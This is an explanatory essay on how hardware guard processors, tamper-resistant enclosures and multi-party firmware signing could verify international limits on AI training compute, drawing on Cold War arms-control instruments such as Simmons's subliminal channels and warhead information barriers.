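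Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a much simpler guard processor (the authors call it a guarantee processor). Ideally, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guard processor, which could encrypt it and sign statements about it with a secret key. If a state broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the key so the state couldn't use it to sign false reports. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

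### What the guard processor can report and restrict

A guard processor could count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a limit on large training runs requires. Training spreads over thousands of chips, so the guard processors have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show how to do this without counting work twice. Each guard processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and passes the list on with the data. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. Chip 1's guard processor then lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip 2, a total of 3,000. If the guard processors kept only running totals, chip 1's guard processor would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. For a million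 chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange.

A developer could still try to hide a large run by splitting it into several smaller ones and feeding the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would have the guard processor accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or if it was at least, say, three months old. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ without inspections would need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which would take more than two years.

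The signed statement can reveal as little as the fact that a model took fewer than a given number of operations. Here the guard processor is only a monitor. It becomes an enforcer if its firmware (its built-in software) also blocks operations that would break a rule. The firmware can also require an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a fixed time. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop.

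No chip can detect what its owner will do with a result. Searching a computer system for weaknesses looks the same whether the owner wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also build a system from several separately trained models, each below the limit. Petrie and colleagues would make the limits stricter to allow for this, and use inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect what the chips cannot.

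In the first, more ambitious version of the idea, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wanted chips to apply internationally agreed rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already described firmware that several parties would renew together through regular updates. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this independently, because many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check and nobody could justify trusting untested hardware that much. They expect early devices to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of each device's owner and location.

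### Three ways to a design that rivals accept

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends the same pairing of enclosure and guard processor, because software proofs still require too much computation to be practical for AI. The rivals then have to agree on who designs the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to settle this.

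The quickest option is to take an existing security chip and let experts from both sides examine it. Commercial chips are a weak starting point because their makers rush products to market and seldom plan for attacks by governments. Open designs such as OpenTitan, a published blueprint for a security chip, avoid some of these problems. But experts examining a finished design may still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

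Alternatively, the two sides could design a new system together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder for either to hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography and experts have no comparable way of proving a design correct.

The factory also has to build the agreed design without hidden changes. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing observers from each bloc there and testing a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With ten altered devices, the chance falls to about 1%. Sampling therefore protects a limit on training much better than it protects the secrecy of a model's weights, because a secret training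 project would need many altered devices, while a single one might be enough to leak the weights.

The remaining way is for each bloc to supply its own version of the sensitive parts, so that each can trust the whole without trusting every component. Aarne and Petrie call these designs "redundant or adversarial" and think they would work best with two blocs, each made up of members that trust one another. Such designs suit rivals that cannot work together closely enough for a joint design.

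### Two processors that must match

In the redundant design, each AI chip has two guard processors built to the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. Everything passes through both. The device continues operating if their outputs match and locks if they don't.

Suppose A owns the chip and B wants a report on it. A signed report leaves the device only if both processors produced it. This protects the rivals against false reports and leaked secrets in the same way as the sealed room in Cankaya's design. In that design, however, a mismatch between the computers need not stop the work in the data centre. A third country can rely on the reports if it believes that A and B would not collude.

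A report needs both processors, but with the lock, either one can stop the chip by producing a different output. Stopping the chip therefore follows the either-of-two rule, which in the earlier example missed only 1% of breaches but doubled the rate of false alarms. Petrie and Aarne note that using processors from several makers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip. With three processors, a vote could settle disagreements, but the rivals would again need a neutral builder.

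The two processors could also disagree by accident. If each pair did so once in a million hours of operation, about five chips a day would lock in a data centre with 200,000 chips, on top of the roughly 96 daily failures that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for a site of that size. An operator could tolerate five more failures, but large training runs depend on thousands of chips working together, and both governments would have to accept an explanation for each lock. A milder setting would withhold the signed report and let the chip keep running, and the governments would then have to find out why no report came.

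Matching outputs is easier for guard processors than for the AI chips they watch, because guard processors mostly do exact work such as counting, hashing and checking signatures. Random numbers are an exception. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for linking chips, each guard processor generates a random key to encrypt the data its chip sends out. Two processors generating keys separately would get different ones, so their encrypted outputs would never match. They would have to create the key together, perhaps with the coin-flip protocol from the Fingerprinting paper. Aarne and Petrie say joining the two processors would be somewhat complicated, but they don't give details.

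### Guarding the part that compares outputs

Some component has to compare the two outputs and lock the device if they differ. If A could open the device and replace that component with one that always reported a match, the second processor would be useless. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that the comparison still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust.

One proposal is to nest several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Bloc A may know a secret way through its own enclosure, but it still has to get through bloc B's, and the same is true in reverse. For each bloc, the protection is therefore as good as the enclosure it made itself, which is the one it has most reason to trust.

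Nesting protects the comparing part only after assembly, so it would not help if the maker had built in a flaw. Aarne and Petrie do not say who would make the part. The comparison is simple, so a circuit that both rivals could inspect completely might be enough, in the spirit of Cankaya's advice to share only parts without logic. Each bloc could also supply its own comparing part, with the device running only if both reported a match.

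Enclosures are also hard to build around AI chips. One of Nvidia's recent chips gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the heat has to get out through a wall that lets no probe in. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through but has no straight path for a probe, or a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. A second enclosure around the first would make cooling harder. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, although they cannot say how much it would cost per device.

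Aarne and Petrie illustrate the cost of duplication with a rise in overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they say would not be fatal. On $10 billion of chips, that would add $500 million. Petrie and Aarne's engineering paper roughly estimates that developers would accept an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulation required it and 20% if there was high-level support. A 10% overhead is more than they expect developers to accept under regulation alone, so a duplicated design would need high-level support. The figures are illustrative, and neither paper calculates the cost of a duplicated device.

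### Enclosures built by the other side

A and B could also avoid duplication by building the enclosures for each other's chips. An enclosure is meant to keep the chip's owner out, so the owner's rival has the strongest reason to make a good one. B would gain nothing from a weak enclosure on A's chips, since A would be the one to exploit it.

B could still hide a backdoor, but to use it B would need physical access to a device inside A's data centre, which A guards. Aarne and Petrie think keeping the maker away from the finished devices would remove many concerns about hidden flaws.

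The same exchange would not work for guard processors, because they handle licences and updates that have to arrive from outside for as long as the chip is in use. If B made the guard processors for A's chips, it could hide a flaw in the licensing and use it to restrict the chips remotely. A's security guards could not stop a shutdown command that arrived as a routine message.

An enclosure that can destroy a chip carries some of the same danger. Petrie and colleagues want the destruction circuit to be entirely separate from the guard processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. That separation would become essential if the rival built the enclosure. A could also ask B for enclosures that only show signs of tampering, and accept inspections in return. This would be enough for an agreement that relies on reports, but not for one that relies on chips enforcing rules by themselves.

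### Signing changes to the rules

Whoever can change a chip's firmware controls the chip, however well its makers built it. Ordinary phones and computers accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it with a private key. FlexHEG devices could require signatures from several parties, just as some missile systems need more than one key.

Petrie and Aarne's version requires k valid signatures from a list of n approvers. The device hashes the new firmware and checks each signature against the signer's public key, ignoring signers who are not on the list and counting each signer only once. It accepts the update when the count reaches k. Small changes, such as moving a threshold within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a complete new version. An update can change the list of approvers or the value of k, so the approvers also decide who will approve future updates.

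Aarne and Petrie start with a few major states or blocs as approvers. All of them must sign any change, so none has to fear that the others will write rules against it. But new restrictions can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Each additional approver makes that problem worse and slows decisions, so Aarne and Petrie would have smaller states share one approver.

A supermajority would be faster, but a state could be outvoted. It can block a change on its own only if it holds more than n − k of the n votes, because the others then cannot reach the k votes needed to pass it. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at n − k, which is one vote too few.) Without a veto, a state might face rules that slowed down a type of chip only it used or pressed it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

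### Rules that expire

If devices could run old firmware forever, a state could ignore any new restriction. Each firmware version therefore expires after a set period, such as three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner has not installed a new version by then, the device locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, when serious bugs are most likely, and longer periods once the firmware is stable.

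If the approvers could not agree on the next version before the current one expired, all the devices would lock at once. Any approver could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly learned to bypass its own guard processors could refuse to sign, leaving its rivals' chips locked while it kept using its own.

Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version without changing it. If one signature were enough for an extension, no state could extract concessions by refusing to sign, but one state could cheat. Suppose A, B and C all sign a stricter version after new evidence of danger. A also secretly signs an extension of the old version and loads it onto the chips in some of its data centres. Those chips can't detect that a newer version exists, so A keeps working under the old rules while the others follow the new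 ones.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old rules in secret but easier to block an extension. If m of n approving states must sign, any m of them can extend the rules in secret, and any n − m + 1 can block an extension by refusing to sign. With five states and m = 3, it takes three states to do either. With three states and m = 2, it takes two, and those two could make demands on the third.

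Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each chip report which version it is running, and that the device prevent its owner from going back to an older one. But a state could move some chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit. A more ambitious remedy would keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG guard processor that numbers everything it signs and does not sign two versions for the same period. Each approver would own the device holding its key and would have the most to gain from breaking into it, so the device would need the same protection as the chips. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

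### A baseline when the rules run out

An expired device could keep working in a limited way under a small set of permanent rules. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights, since no later update could remove them. The rules might allow any computation on clusters too small to be dangerous, and approved models with safeguards on larger ones.

A baseline would reduce the harm from a failed negotiation. Hospitals and companies could keep using approved models while governments argued, and states might accept majority voting more readily if the worst outcome was a return to the baseline. Major states would probably still refuse to risk an indefinite halt to their most advanced research.

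The main difficulty is that nobody could force an owner to accept a correction to a permanent rule. If the baseline contained a loophole, owners could keep exploiting it for as long as the chips lasted. A generous baseline would weaken every later agreement, while a very strict one would hardly differ from a lock. Petrie and colleagues do not expect early versions to include a permanent baseline.

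### How many signatures

If each approver independently accepts a needed update with probability 0.9, two approvers who must both sign will pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and five who must all sign will pass it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If four of five signatures are enough, the chance rises to 92%, which is the 59% chance that all five sign plus the 33% chance that exactly one refuses (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1).

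A higher threshold makes forgery harder. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each approver's key, again independently. The chance of stealing all five keys is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%. The chance of stealing at least four is roughly 100 times higher, at about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000.

| Signatures needed | A needed update passes | Four quarterly updates in a row pass | A thief gets enough keys |
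|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% | 43% | 0.25% |
| All of five | 59% | 12% | 0.00003% |
| Four of five | 92% | 71% | 0.003% |
| Three of five | 99% | 97% | 0.12% |

On these figures, requiring four signatures instead of five adds very little risk of theft and prevents most of the failed updates. The main drawback is political, because each approver loses its veto. The third column shows why expiry needs an extension rule. If all five had to sign a new version every quarter and nobody could extend the old one, the devices would have only a 12% chance of getting through a year without locking.

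Approvers are unlikely to act independently. If two of the five always voted together, the chance of getting four signatures would fall from 92% to about 87%, because a refusal by the pair would block the update. The theft figures depend even more on independence. If all five approvers kept their keys in the same type of device, a 1-in-1,000 chance that a thief found a flaw in it would alone be more than 30 times the 0.003% in the table. Approvers would therefore be safer with different key-storage devices, for much the same reason that the blocs would make separate guard processors.

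The chance of refusal also depends on the update. An approver that benefits from delay will refuse exactly when the update matters most, so the 90% figure is more reliable for routine corrections than for new restrictions.

### Whether states would stay in

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of when two rival blocs would keep such an agreement. They value keeping it at 1, and both losing an AI race and a catastrophe that harms both sides at 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins. Breaking it is then worth W × (1 − d) × p on average, and a bloc stays in as long as this is less than 1.

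Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and d = 10% as reasonable values. They base d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, a bloc would break the agreement only if it thought its chance of winning was above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep the chance below that. But the result depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%.

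In the model, even a bloc that is certain to win gains nothing by breaking the agreement if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, where W is the value of winning relative to the agreement, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. If winning were worth four times as much as the agreement, the risk would have to exceed 75%, not 25%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this part of the model is unrealistic, since a bloc sure of winning could slow down to reduce the danger.

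They also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. Giving defeat a value of 0.3 instead of 0, with the other values unchanged, lowers the threshold from 74% to about 68%. The model treats every breach as a complete break, although real disputes would often begin with something ambiguous, such as a refused inspection.

A bloc that is ahead has less reason to join. Aarne and Petrie say that a bloc with an 80% chance of winning could still benefit from joining. At W = 1.5, that is true only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%, which is higher than their own figure of 10%. The bloc that is behind could make up the difference with concessions.

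In the model, if chips only report, a state can break the agreement suddenly, but its rival can respond as soon as it finds out, which keeps p close to one half. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around the rules can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reports to be more stable in most cases. They see a stronger case for enforcement if a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage, which they considered implausible in 2025. Their argument favours the milder setting for mismatched processors, in which the chip withholds its report and keeps running.

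### Hardware in 2026

The closest product on the market is confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts data while working on it and signs a statement of what software it is running. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked only within a single server. Nvidia has since announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them and calls it the first platform to do this across a whole rack. This would help with one of flexHEG's problems, keeping data secret as it moves between chips.

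*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that these systems rely on the chip vendor's hardware so that customers need not trust the cloud company. A Chinese ministry would still have to trust a chip designed by an American company. The chips also provide much less protection than a tamper-resistant enclosure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for AI facilities that face the most capable attackers, notes that makers of commercial AI chips do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. It adds that on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, memory isolation depends on a separate processor. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes that dependence.

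Standards are also at an early stage. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Aarne argued that governments need precise standards before they can mandate such checks or sign agreements about them. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first public draft of *Hardware-Enabled Security*, which concerns security for federal information systems, not checks between rival states. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, by Cankaya and colleagues, still listed tamper-proof enclosures and monitors built into memory chips as proposals.

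Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. They estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of advanced AI work. If the makers started at the end of 2026, protected chips would replace unprotected ones some time between late 2030 and late 2034. Replacing only the network card, which handles traffic between servers, could take two to four years if it fitted easily into existing systems. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside project to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their plan covers one guard processor, so adding a second one from a rival bloc, and the part that compares the two, would take more work.

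## Arms-control instruments that two rivals both had to trust

Decades before anyone proposed guard processors for AI chips, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for instruments that could be placed in one country and send reports to the other. Arms-control specialists call the monitored party the host, because the instrument is on its territory, and the verifying party the inspector. The inspector had to believe the reports, and the host had to believe that the instrument sent nothing else.

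Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent much of his career on this problem. He found a way to make the reports trustworthy, but also found that a message the host could read in full might still contain hidden information.

### Seismic stations that the host could read

To detect small underground nuclear tests, inspectors want seismometers inside the host country. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, describes one design in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Digging them out would shake them, so they would probably record the tampering. Random inspections would serve as a further check.

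The data still had to leave through the host's territory, where the host could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. Ordinary encryption would prevent this, but then the host could not tell whether the signal contained seismic data or the results of spying. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a compromise, message authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read every message but cannot forge one that the inspector would accept.

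In his example, a message is 48 bits long. The station adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits together. The inspector decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A host that made up an encrypted message would have a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of producing those zeros. The host also could not cut the zeros off a real message and attach them to a false one, because encryption mixes them with the rest of the message.

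The host also needs a way to decrypt the station's messages. In a traditional cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that had the key in advance could forge messages. The host would therefore get the key only after each message had gone out, and would have to trust the station until then. Public-key ciphers, which appeared in the 1970s, use different keys for encrypting and decrypting. With one of these, the host could hold the decryption key from the start and check each message before passing it on, but could not forge one.

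Anderson adds two precautions. The station would generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that a state could not disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged it. If one side built the stations, it would make several and let the other side take some apart to check for hidden functions.

Simmons went further in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), which chains together two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. In outline, A's and B's modules each authenticate a reading, and it counts as genuine only if both checks succeed. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and a forger would need the cooperation of every party. An outside arbiter can also check the data, and neither party has to keep the data secret from the other.

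This scheme applies the both-of-two rule to messages and resembles Cankaya's later sealed room. Simmons considered the problem technically solved after nearly two decades of work, but he had assumed from the start that the sensor worked properly and that any deception would involve its data. If the sensor were rigged, two valid signatures would prove only that nobody had changed its reading afterwards.

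### Counting missiles without finding them

The missile plan was harder to verify, because the United States had to keep secret which silos held missiles. In the late 1970s, American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy their land-based missiles. One idea was to move the missiles among a much larger number of silos, so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. The press called it the missile shell game. The Soviet Union would then need a way to check that the United States had not hidden extra missiles in the empty silos.

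Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, dates the proposal to 1978 and says it was meant to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's account, giant trucks would move 100 missiles, and the trucks were built so that observers could not tell whether one was loaded.

According to ScienceBlogs (2018), which summarises Simmons's recollections, the defence company TRW worked out the details with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for codes. Each silo would have a sealed unit that destroyed itself if anyone opened it. The unit would contain sensors to detect a missile, a transmitter, and a cipher module built by the Soviets. It would also have a serial number, and only the Americans would know which silo it belonged to. The Soviets could query all 1,000 units and count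 the replies that reported a missile. More than 100 such replies would mean a breach.

The Soviets needed each reply to carry a signature that they could verify and the Americans could not forge. Otherwise, the Americans could have answered "no missile" for a silo that held one. The Americans needed the reply to reveal only one bit, whether or not a missile was present. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo, since ten bits have 1,024 possible values.

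ScienceBlogs reports that the experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia, which was supposed to help with the hardware and was not responsible for the ciphers. Simmons saw almost immediately that the Soviet module could hide information about the missile's location in its signature.

Some of the history is doubtful. A ScienceBlogs reader pointed out that SALT II, the arms-limitation treaty the two countries signed in 1979, did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the newer MX. The best-known shell-game plan was for the MX, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. The flaw would be the same with either missile.

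### How a signature can carry hidden bits

The host in these schemes checks a message by decrypting it and confirming that it contains only what the agreement allows. Simmons realised that this check can miss a hidden bit. Suppose the module secretly has two encryption keys, and messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same text. The module uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds "missile" and is satisfied. The inspector, who knows both secret keys, encrypts "missile" with each and sees which result matches the message it received.

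In this version every hidden bit weakens the protection against forgery by one bit, because it doubles the number of encrypted messages the inspector will accept. With the 16 zeros in the earlier example, hiding ten bits would leave only six bits of protection, and a forger would succeed once in 64 attempts. Simmons recalls that the first channels could carry only a couple of bits, but a module that hid two bits in each reply could still send a ten-bit address in five replies.

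Newer digital signatures removed the cost. Many of them require the signer to pick a fresh random number for each message, and the signer can put a hidden message there instead. Simmons shows this for a scheme that the cryptographer Taher ElGamal had recently proposed. The signer has a permanent secret number u. For each message m, it picks a random number r, computes x from r with a formula that outsiders cannot reverse, and finds a y that satisfies

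m = u × x + r × y.

It then sends m, x and y. In a toy version, the arithmetic wraps round at 22, much as hours wrap round at 12. Let u be 7 and the message be 19. If the signer chooses r = 3, the formula (with suitable public numbers) gives x = 10. Then y has to be 5, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 85, which wraps round to 19 (85 − 66). The host can confirm with a public key that the signature is valid, but it cannot work out r. An accomplice who knows that u is 7 can subtract 7 × 10 from 19, which gives 15 after wrapping round, and solve 5 × r = 15 to get the hidden message, 3.

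In practice, the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Anderson describes a cruder trick that works even if the accomplice does not know u. The module tries random numbers until ten agreed binary digits of the signature match the address it is meant to send. That takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is easy for a modern computer. Sealing the unit before it generates its keys would not prevent this, because whoever built the module decides how it picks its numbers.

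Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, such as a version of RSA without random numbers, so the signer has no choice. The coin-flip protocol in the Fingerprinting paper serves the same purpose for the random fields in network traffic.

The NSA accepted that Simmons's channel worked in theory but thought it would be easy to block in practice, ScienceBlogs reports. The plan was abandoned anyway, which Simmons attributed to cost. The episode is therefore weak evidence that hidden channels make a shared device unworkable. It is better evidence that reviewers can miss such channels, since they had approved a device with a one-bit output without noticing that it could send more.

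### Confirming a warhead behind an information barrier

Cold War treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and silos, which satellites and inspectors can count. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a warhead. As *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* explains, the inspector wants proof that the object is genuine and of the declared type, while the host wants to keep its design secret.

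Plutonium emits gamma rays that pass through a container at characteristic energies, and a good detector can use them to identify the plutonium and estimate its composition. But the same measurements could help a skilled physicist reconstruct parts of the weapon's design. An information barrier is a set of electronics and procedures that compares the full measurement with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only the result, such as a green or red light. The instrument then erases the raw data.

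The criteria can take two forms. An attribute test checks general properties, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed minimum of weapons-grade plutonium. The thresholds can be public, but a can of plutonium that was never part of a warhead could pass. A template test compares the object with a stored measurement of a reference warhead. It is harder to fool, but that measurement is secret, and the inspector has to be confident that the reference was a real warhead.

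Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) for template tests. It paired a high-resolution gamma-ray detector with a specially built computer that had no permanent memory, so switching it off would erase the secret data. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) used a simpler detector that recorded less detail, kept its electronics in a tamper-evident enclosure, and used cryptography to show whether anyone had altered a template. Both were working demonstrators, but no treaty required either.

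The Trilateral Initiative came closest to real use. The United States, Russia and the IAEA began it in 1996 so that the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in secret shapes. The agency's staff could not see the measurements, because IAEA inspectors come from many countries and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. The three parties settled on attribute tests behind an information barrier and drafted a model legal agreement. In 2000, American laboratories showed a Russian delegation a related system at Los Alamos that measured a real weapon component. The Initiative ended in 2002, and neither government had placed material under the arrangement. By then the main obstacle was political, as neither was pressing to put it into practice.

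The United Kingdom and Norway started their own project on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so its engineers could play inspectors who must not learn any secrets. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, and Norway played the host, using a radioactive source as a stand-in for a warhead. They also designed an information barrier, a portable box with a detector and lights that indicate whether an object contains weapons-grade plutonium. The project produced prototypes and much practical experience, but there was no dismantlement agreement in which to use them.

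### Who supplies the instrument

If the host supplies the instrument, the inspector has to worry about a hidden switch, which could turn the light green whenever a technician taps the case in a certain rhythm. If the inspector supplies it, the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter or memory.

Once an instrument has measured a warhead, the host can never be sure that it holds no trace of the measurement, and will not let it leave. The inspector therefore can't take it home to check for tampering. The host's security officials will also want the final say over any electronics near a warhead, so many designs assume equipment that the host supplies or at least keeps afterwards.

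One answer is for the host to build several identical units and let the inspector choose at random which one to use on the warhead and which one to take apart in its own laboratory. The dismantled unit has never been near a warhead, so taking it apart reveals no secrets about one. If the inspector builds the units, the roles reverse. Anderson describes this practice, known as cut and choose, for the seismic stations.

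Suppose the host builds ten units and rigs five. It gets away with cheating only if the inspector uses a rigged unit (probability 5/10) and then takes apart a clean one (probability 5/9). The combined chance is about 28%, and rigging more or fewer units would lower it. If the inspector takes apart four units, the host's best chance falls to about 11%.

This protects the inspector against a few bad units, but not against a flaw built into all of them that the inspector's laboratory can't find. The method therefore depends on how well the laboratory can understand the unit it opens, and complicated units are much harder to understand.

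Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University responded by making the electronics extremely simple. They built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with tens of billions in a modern AI chip, and its circuits are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers had no reason to hide a flaw in it for cheating in a future warhead inspection, and either side can buy old chips second-hand. The prototype compares gamma-ray measurements with a stored template. It works in the laboratory, but no government has adopted it.

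Old chips solve only part of the problem, because the detector, the power supply and the circuits that convert the detector's signals into numbers also need checking. The software also has to be short enough for both sides to read. Somebody could tamper with a chip after buying it, although both sides could compare it with others from the same period.

### Measurements that never contain the secret

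Some physicists have tried to avoid the problem by ensuring that the detector never records the secret. New Atlas' *How to verify nuclear treaties without giving away secrets* describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The inspector lines up the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the core of a warhead, with an object called a reciprocal, which is thin where the pit is thick and thick where the pit is thin. A beam that passes through both produces the same uniform picture for every genuine pit, so the picture reveals nothing about the pit's shape. Sandia Lab News' *Overcoming the trust barrier in NW verification measurements* describes another method, developed at Sandia, that confirms a warhead in real time without revealing design data.

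This approach gives the host less reason to fear the inspectors' equipment, because the equipment holds no secrets. But the host has to make the reciprocal, which is as secret as the pit, so a cheating host could make a false pit and a matching reciprocal. The inspectors therefore need at least one object that is certainly genuine. They could get one by arriving at a missile base at short notice and picking a warhead at random, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads* proposes this kind of random selection as a possible solution by itself, with tagged and sealed containers to show that nobody swapped the warheads on the way to dismantlement.

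### The instruments that did become routine

Several instruments went into regular use, and the clearest example involved two Soviet missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell them apart from the outside. The missiles carried different warheads that gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could distinguish them with a neutron detector (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A neutron count reveals far less about a warhead's design than a full gamma-ray spectrum, and the detector was simple enough for both sides to understand.

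Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems of each type, including those of the INF Treaty and of START and New START, which limited long-range weapons. On-site inspections under these treaties mostly involved simple measurements. The failures Baker describes came from weaker systems. The main failure was that IAEA inspections concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, which better instruments at the declared sites would not have detected.

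Other treaties used no shared instruments. Under some of them, Baker notes, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and presumably on spies. The satellites were separately built monitors, each trusted only by its owner, and they worked for decades. But the two sides' satellites did not have to agree before a government acted, and neither side had to let the other's equipment into its bases. This history is evidence that separate monitors can work, but it offers little evidence about requiring them to agree.

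Sampling could also replace the sealed units in the silos. Anderson says that a later missile treaty let the Soviets name, for example, 20 silos for the Americans to uncap for viewing by satellite. With 100 missiles in 1,000 silos, the Soviets would expect to see two. If the Americans had secretly doubled the force to 200, the Soviets would expect to see four, but about one time in five they would see two or fewer, so a single inspection is a poor count. After ten inspections, with the missiles reshuffled each time, the expected totals would be 20 and 40, which are hard to confuse. Each inspection would reveal where a few missiles were, but the Americans could move them again.

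The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the biggest success and the strongest evidence that rivals can share a complicated system. By Baker's count, it has about 300 sensor stations around the world, which send their data to an international centre in Vienna. That centre took over in February 2000 from a prototype near Washington that had served as a testbed for several years, according to *Seismology and CTBT Verification*. A Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. With a shared secret key, any state able to check a message could also forge one, which would be a serious weakness in a network with many members.

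The network works although the treaty has not entered into force, and it is far more complicated than a neutron detector. Its seismic records are not secret, so many governments can examine the same data, stations in different countries can confirm each other's readings, and a single rigged station would stand out. An information barrier allows none of these checks, because its purpose is to prevent anyone from seeing the data behind the verdict.

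Rivals have therefore shared complicated systems when the data were open, and simple instruments when the data were sensitive. No complicated device that handled one side's secrets and gave the other only a verdict has gone into routine use. This is the strongest historical argument for separate devices, but politics also explains part of the record. Several of the warhead projects stopped because no treaty needed them, and nobody knows whether both sides would have accepted the instruments if a treaty had. van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a nuclear test ban in the 1980s misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. Opponents of a warhead treaty could have done the same with any information barrier.

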